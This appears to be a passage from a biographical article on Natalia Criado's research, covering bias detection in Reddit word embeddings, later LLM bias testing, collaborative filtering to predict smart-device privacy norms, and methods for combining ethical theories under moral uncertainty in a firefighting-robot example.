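Ferrer and colleagues conclude that computer scientists need to work with lawyers, ethicists and social scientists. They do not explain how such a group should decide a disputed case, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to put social morality into technical form. One of their proposals, which recalls the agents in Criado's thesis, is that developers could give an AI system norms against discrimination as part of its knowledge. The system could then recognise when something it has learned leads to discriminatory decisions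 and alert a human expert.

### Biased language on Reddit

Criado also worked on bias in language. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (Ferrer, van Nuenen, Such and Criado, 2020) presents a method for finding biases that starts from the words each online community uses. Earlier researchers had tested for stereotypes that they chose in advance, such as an association between men and careers. Those tests can miss the prejudices of a community with its own slang.

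They trained a separate language model on comments from each of four Reddit forums. Each model represents a word as a vector of 200 numbers and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. To study gender, they averaged the vectors of male words such as "he", "son" and "father", and separately those of female words such as "she", "daughter" and "mother". They defined a word's bias as its similarity to the male average minus its similarity to the female average. They then grouped the most biased adjectives by meaning and labelled the groups using an existing system of semantic categories.

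They analysed 2.8 million comments from r/TheRedPill, a forum in a network of misogynist communities. The adjectives closest to women mostly concerned anatomy, sexual relationships and appearance, while those closest to men most often concerned power. For example, "flirtatious" was closer to women and "visionary" was closer to men. A forum for dating advice did not show this pattern and seemed slightly biased against men. In r/atheism, the words closest to Islam were more negative than those closest to Christianity and often concerned crime or violence. In r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the adjectives closest to Hispanic surnames included "illegal" and "undocumented".

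Some evidence suggests that the method detects real patterns. When Ferrer and colleagues applied it to a model trained on Google News, they found the gender stereotypes that earlier researchers had reported. Ten models trained on random halves of the r/TheRedPill comments also gave similar results. But the vectors show only which words appear in similar contexts, and a forum that condemns a stereotype may use much the same words as one that endorses it. Ferrer and colleagues describe their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive", especially for r/atheism, where members discuss many religions. They add that only human readers can judge why a bias arises and how much bias is acceptable.

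### Bias testing since then

These methods suited the systems of their time. The norms require decisions with a few countable outcomes, such as good and bad credit risks. A chatbot produces free text, so a tester has to choose what to ask it and how to score the replies before comparing groups.

Early bias tests for language models relied on fixed sentence templates. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes later tests that ask a model open-ended questions, and criticises fixed question sets because they provide no systematic way to find the topics where bias is most likely. Testers can score the replies with a second program that classifies them, or by counting words from a list of harmful terms. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that such methods need only the text a model generates, so they also work on commercial models whose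 internals are secret.

Some of the new tests look similar to the norms of 2020. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes CAFFE, a format in which each test case specifies the prompt's intent, the conversational context, the input variants and the fairness threshold the model should meet. Someone has to choose that threshold, just as Criado's users have to choose x.

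The UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge key findings* also warns that purely technical ways of reducing bias have limits and may risk breaching equality law. The findings come from a programme that funded four projects on fairness in AI. A student at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which Criado helped to found, has taken up the same problem in a project called AID: Attesting AI Discrimination. According to the centre, one of the project's aims is to help AI systems comply with the UK Equality Act.

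## Return to Valencia, privacy preferences and moral uncertainty (2021 to 2026)

UPV appointed Criado as a Profesora Titular de Universidad in its Department of Computer Systems and Computation on 22 July 2021, after she won a competition that the university had opened in March. Spain's official gazette published the appointment on 5 August (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución de 22 de julio de 2021*, 2021). Profesor titular is the lower of the two tenured civil-service grades at Spanish public universities, below catedrático, and roughly matches an associate professor elsewhere.

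By 2023 Criado also belonged to VRAIN, the university's artificial intelligence research institute. UPV-VRAIN's *Leadership Team* page lists Botti, one of her doctoral supervisors, as its director. In 2023 Such listed affiliations with both VRAIN and King's College London. RUVID (2026), a network of Valencian universities, describes him as a catedrático (full professor) at UPV.

Some undated web pages still list Criado at King's, but her 2023 papers give UPV as her only affiliation. She kept working with colleagues in London, and the two King's projects where she was an investigator, DADD and SAIS, continued after her move. Her post at UPV is permanent, so she presumably still held it in December 2026. A brief search that month found no paper, talk or interview of hers from 2025 or 2026, and no public statement on AI safety or regulation.

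### Predicting what a user would allow

Criado's privacy research turned to devices such as smart speakers, which pass personal data to manufacturers, apps and other devices. With Xiao Zhan, Stefan Sarkadi and Such, she published a model in 2022 that learns which information a smart assistant may share. It uses contextual integrity, the theory behind her earlier work on social networks. In *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023) put the model's accuracy at 70 to 80 per cent. However, they objected that it needs a description of the possible contexts, which differ between kinds of device.

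People often agree to a device's requests just to get on with what they were doing. In one example from Serramia and colleagues, a user in a hurry asks an assistant about the weather. The weather app first asks for access to the user's contacts so that it can recommend itself to them, and the user says yes. Serramia and colleagues also cite research in which people ignored cookie banners 70 per cent of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10 per cent of the time. Instead of having devices ask their users, they proposed collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought.

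William Seymour of King's joined them to turn the proposal into a working method. *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) expresses each preference as a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). Suppose a user has refused to share data with the speaker's manufacturer or the internet provider, but has not answered about outside developers. Two other people have answered about the manufacturer and the developers, one refusing both and the other accepting both.

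The method compares two people only on questions both have answered, here the one about the manufacturer, and adds up the differences between their answers. The first person differs from the user by 0 and the second by 2, so the method relies on the first person and predicts −1, a refusal. With more data, it averages the answers of everyone within a set distance of the user, and adds the next nearest people if there are too few.

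Adding up differences makes people seem more alike when they have answered few of the same questions. Two people who disagree by one point on one of five shared questions count as closer than two who disagree by one point on each of two questions out of thirty.

The last step turns the prediction into a norm. With thresholds of −0.25 and 0.25, for example, the device must not share the data if the prediction is below −0.25, and may share it if the prediction is above 0.25. Between the thresholds there is no norm, and the device can ask the user. The earlier proposal would have obliged a device to do whatever its user strongly favoured. The full method only permits it, which makes more sense for privacy because someone who is happy for a health app to know their heart rate may not want the device to send it at every opportunity.

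Another version adjusts the thresholds to the confidence of the prediction. At full confidence, it permits sharing when the prediction is 1/3 or higher, but forbids it only when the prediction is −2/3 or lower. A prediction of 0.5 would let the device share without asking, while a prediction of −0.5 would produce no norm, so the device would have to ask. People who lean towards privacy would therefore face more questions than people who lean towards sharing.

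### How good are the predictions?

The test data came from a survey of 1,737 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable they found different ways of sharing data from a smart assistant. The survey had 825 questions about 15 types of data, such as emails and health records, and each person answered about 170 of them. Serramia and colleagues picked 347 people and hid a fifth of each person's answers. They predicted the hidden answers from about 71 of that person's other answers and from the responses of the remaining 1,390 people. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and the real answer.

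| People tested | Similar people's answers | Average of all answers | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Sample without people who gave uniform answers | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| The 100 people with the most varied answers | 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.88 |

The method can identify people with minority views, which an overall average cannot. Most people disliked sharing video-call data with the assistant's provider, but the method correctly identified many of those who approved. The average error of 0.6 points does not measure how often a device would share data its user wanted to keep private.

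In a smaller study, 47 participants each answered 32 questions and then rated three norms predicted for them and three random ones. The predicted norms scored higher, but they closed only 24 per cent of the gap between the random norms' average rating and a perfect 5. The difference was modest partly because a random norm that either permits or forbids something will often match what a person wants. Serramia and colleagues also doubt that people would give a perfect score even to norms that matched their true preferences.

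Higher confidence went with smaller errors, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.74, so a device could ask its user when confidence is low. Nearly all of this correlation came from how much the similar people agreed with one another. How closely they resembled the user hardly mattered, perhaps because the confidence formula caps their distance from the user at 1, and differences summed over five or more questions can easily exceed 1.

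The method requires someone to collect answers about privacy from a large pool of users, and those answers are personal data too. It also assumes that each device has only one user. Serramia, Criado and Luck had suggested that norms could help a family with a shared speaker reach a consensus, and they followed with a 2024 paper on norms for several users.

Other researchers have since built a chatbot that lets users state their privacy norms and revise them in conversation (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*). It shares nothing about a user's likes and dislikes without permission. If the user bans something and later permits part of it, the chatbot treats the permission as an exception. If the user permits something and later issues a broader ban, the ban overrides the permission. The chatbot responded correctly in all 1,536 test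 dialogues, although these were synthetic. It cannot yet weigh the norms of several people. Predictions like those of Serramia and colleagues could supply norms for users who never state their own.

### A robot with two ethical theories

Criado also studied how a machine that acts on behalf of many people should choose when they disagree about ethics. She worked on this with Such and with Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil of King's. The doctoral training centre she helped to found supported the research.

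Earlier researchers had often built a single ethical theory into a machine. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) argue in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that a society with diverse moral views is unlikely to accept such a machine. They instead give the machine several theories, each with a credence between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. A credence here mainly represents how widely a society supports a theory, rather than one person's confidence in it, which is the usual meaning in philosophy. Each theory also scores every available action, with higher scores for better actions.

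The most influential way to combine the theories is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which the philosopher William MacAskill proposed. MEC multiplies an action's score under each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. It selects the action with the highest total.

In the paper's example, a small firefighting robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway about five minutes before the human firefighters. The room on the right is burning, and someone has collapsed inside. The room on the left has a closed door and four registered residents, and the robot estimates a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot has time to deal with only one room.

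A utilitarian theory, which counts expected lives saved, favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average. A deontological theory, which here imposes an absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger, favours the right room. Nearly everyone with a stake in the robot supports utilitarianism, so utilitarianism has a credence of 0.99 and deontology 0.01.

| Room | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | MEC total |
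|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of deontology, even though that theory has only 1 per cent of the credence. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The result would be the same with any credence in deontology above 1 in 9,001, because the deontological scores for the two rooms differ by 9,000 points and the utilitarian scores by only 1.

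This result assumes that both theories use the same numerical scale, so that a deontological −1,000 is 500 times as bad as a utilitarian −2. MEC requires this assumption, and Szabo and colleagues adopt it because they want to offer alternatives to MEC. If the deontological scores were divided by 1,000, MEC would send the robot left, by −1.09 to −1.99. Szabo and colleagues argue that rescaling cannot simply remove such differences, because some moral views involve much higher stakes. International law, for example, forbids torture even to prevent a catastrophe. They take no position on where the scores should come from.

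### Replacing the average

Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism mathematically. A group of theories dominates if using that group alone gives the same ranking of actions as using all the theories, while using only the other theories gives a different ranking. A method is k-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and actions, one can add a dominant group of theories whose total credence is at most k. A method that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

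They prove that MEC is Pascalian by constructing a new theory that determines the choice however low its credence. If the new theory has credence c, it gives the actions scores of m/c, 2m/c, 3m/c and so on, with the highest score for an action that the existing theories do not favour. MEC multiplies these scores by c, which cancels the credence and leaves m, 2m and 3m. The number m only has to exceed any gap between the existing totals. For a purely utilitarian robot, with scores of −1 and −2, m = 5 is enough. A new theory with a credence of one in a million could send the robot right by scoring the left room at 5 million and the right room at 10 million.

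Maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst-case score, is also Pascalian. It ignores credence altogether.

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives, both of which limit the influence of extreme scores. The k-trimmed mean sorts the theories by their scores for an action. It drops theories from the bottom as long as their combined credence is at most k, does the same from the top, and averages the rest. With k = 0.1, the robot drops deontology, which has a credence of only 0.01. This leaves −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left. (The formula as printed gives −0.99 and −1.98, because it does not divide by the remaining credence, but the order is the same.)

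They prove that the trimmed mean avoids fanaticism for credences up to k but not above it. With k = 0.1, deontology has no influence on the robot's decision at a credence of 0.10 but determines it at 0.11.

The second alternative chooses the action with the highest weighted median. An action's weighted median is the score for which the theories that score it lower have at most half the total credence, and the theories that score it higher also have at most half. In the example, the medians are again −1 and −2, so the robot goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this method is not k-fanatical for any k below one half.

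The median has a drawback when support is almost even. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.51 and deontology has 0.49. The medians are still the utilitarian scores, so the robot goes left, and would do so even if deontology scored the left room at minus a billion. If each theory has a credence of exactly 0.5, the method averages the two scores for each room, and the robot goes right.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring every other theory once one has more than half the credence may seem "a steep price" for avoiding fanaticism. They respond that there is a trade-off between sensitivity to stakes and sensitivity to credence, and that the best compromise is probably a trimmed mean with a moderate k. (The paper prints "k-trimmed Highest Median" here, apparently by mistake.) They leave the choice of k to future work. For the robot with credences of 0.51 and 0.49, though, changing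 k only changes which theory determines the choice. If k is below 0.49, the method drops neither theory and the robot goes right, but otherwise it drops deontology and the robot goes left.

The median can also let a theory with very little credence determine the choice. Szabo and colleagues also describe an optimistic deontology that scores the left room at 1,000 and the right room at 2,000. Suppose this theory and the original deontology each have a credence of 0.49, and utilitarianism has 0.02. Theories with 98 per cent of the credence favour the right room. But the original deontology gives both rooms their lowest scores and the optimistic one gives both their highest, so the medians are the utilitarian scores, −1 for the left room and −2 for the right. The robot therefore goes left, whereas under MEC it would go right.

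This case does not contradict the theorem. A method is defined as fanatical only if a small minority could take over from every starting point, so one counterexample shows that it is not fanatical. The proof starts from a single theory with all the credence, which still has more than half after low-credence theories are added. The median therefore protects one theory that holds a majority of the credence, but not a majority divided among several theories.
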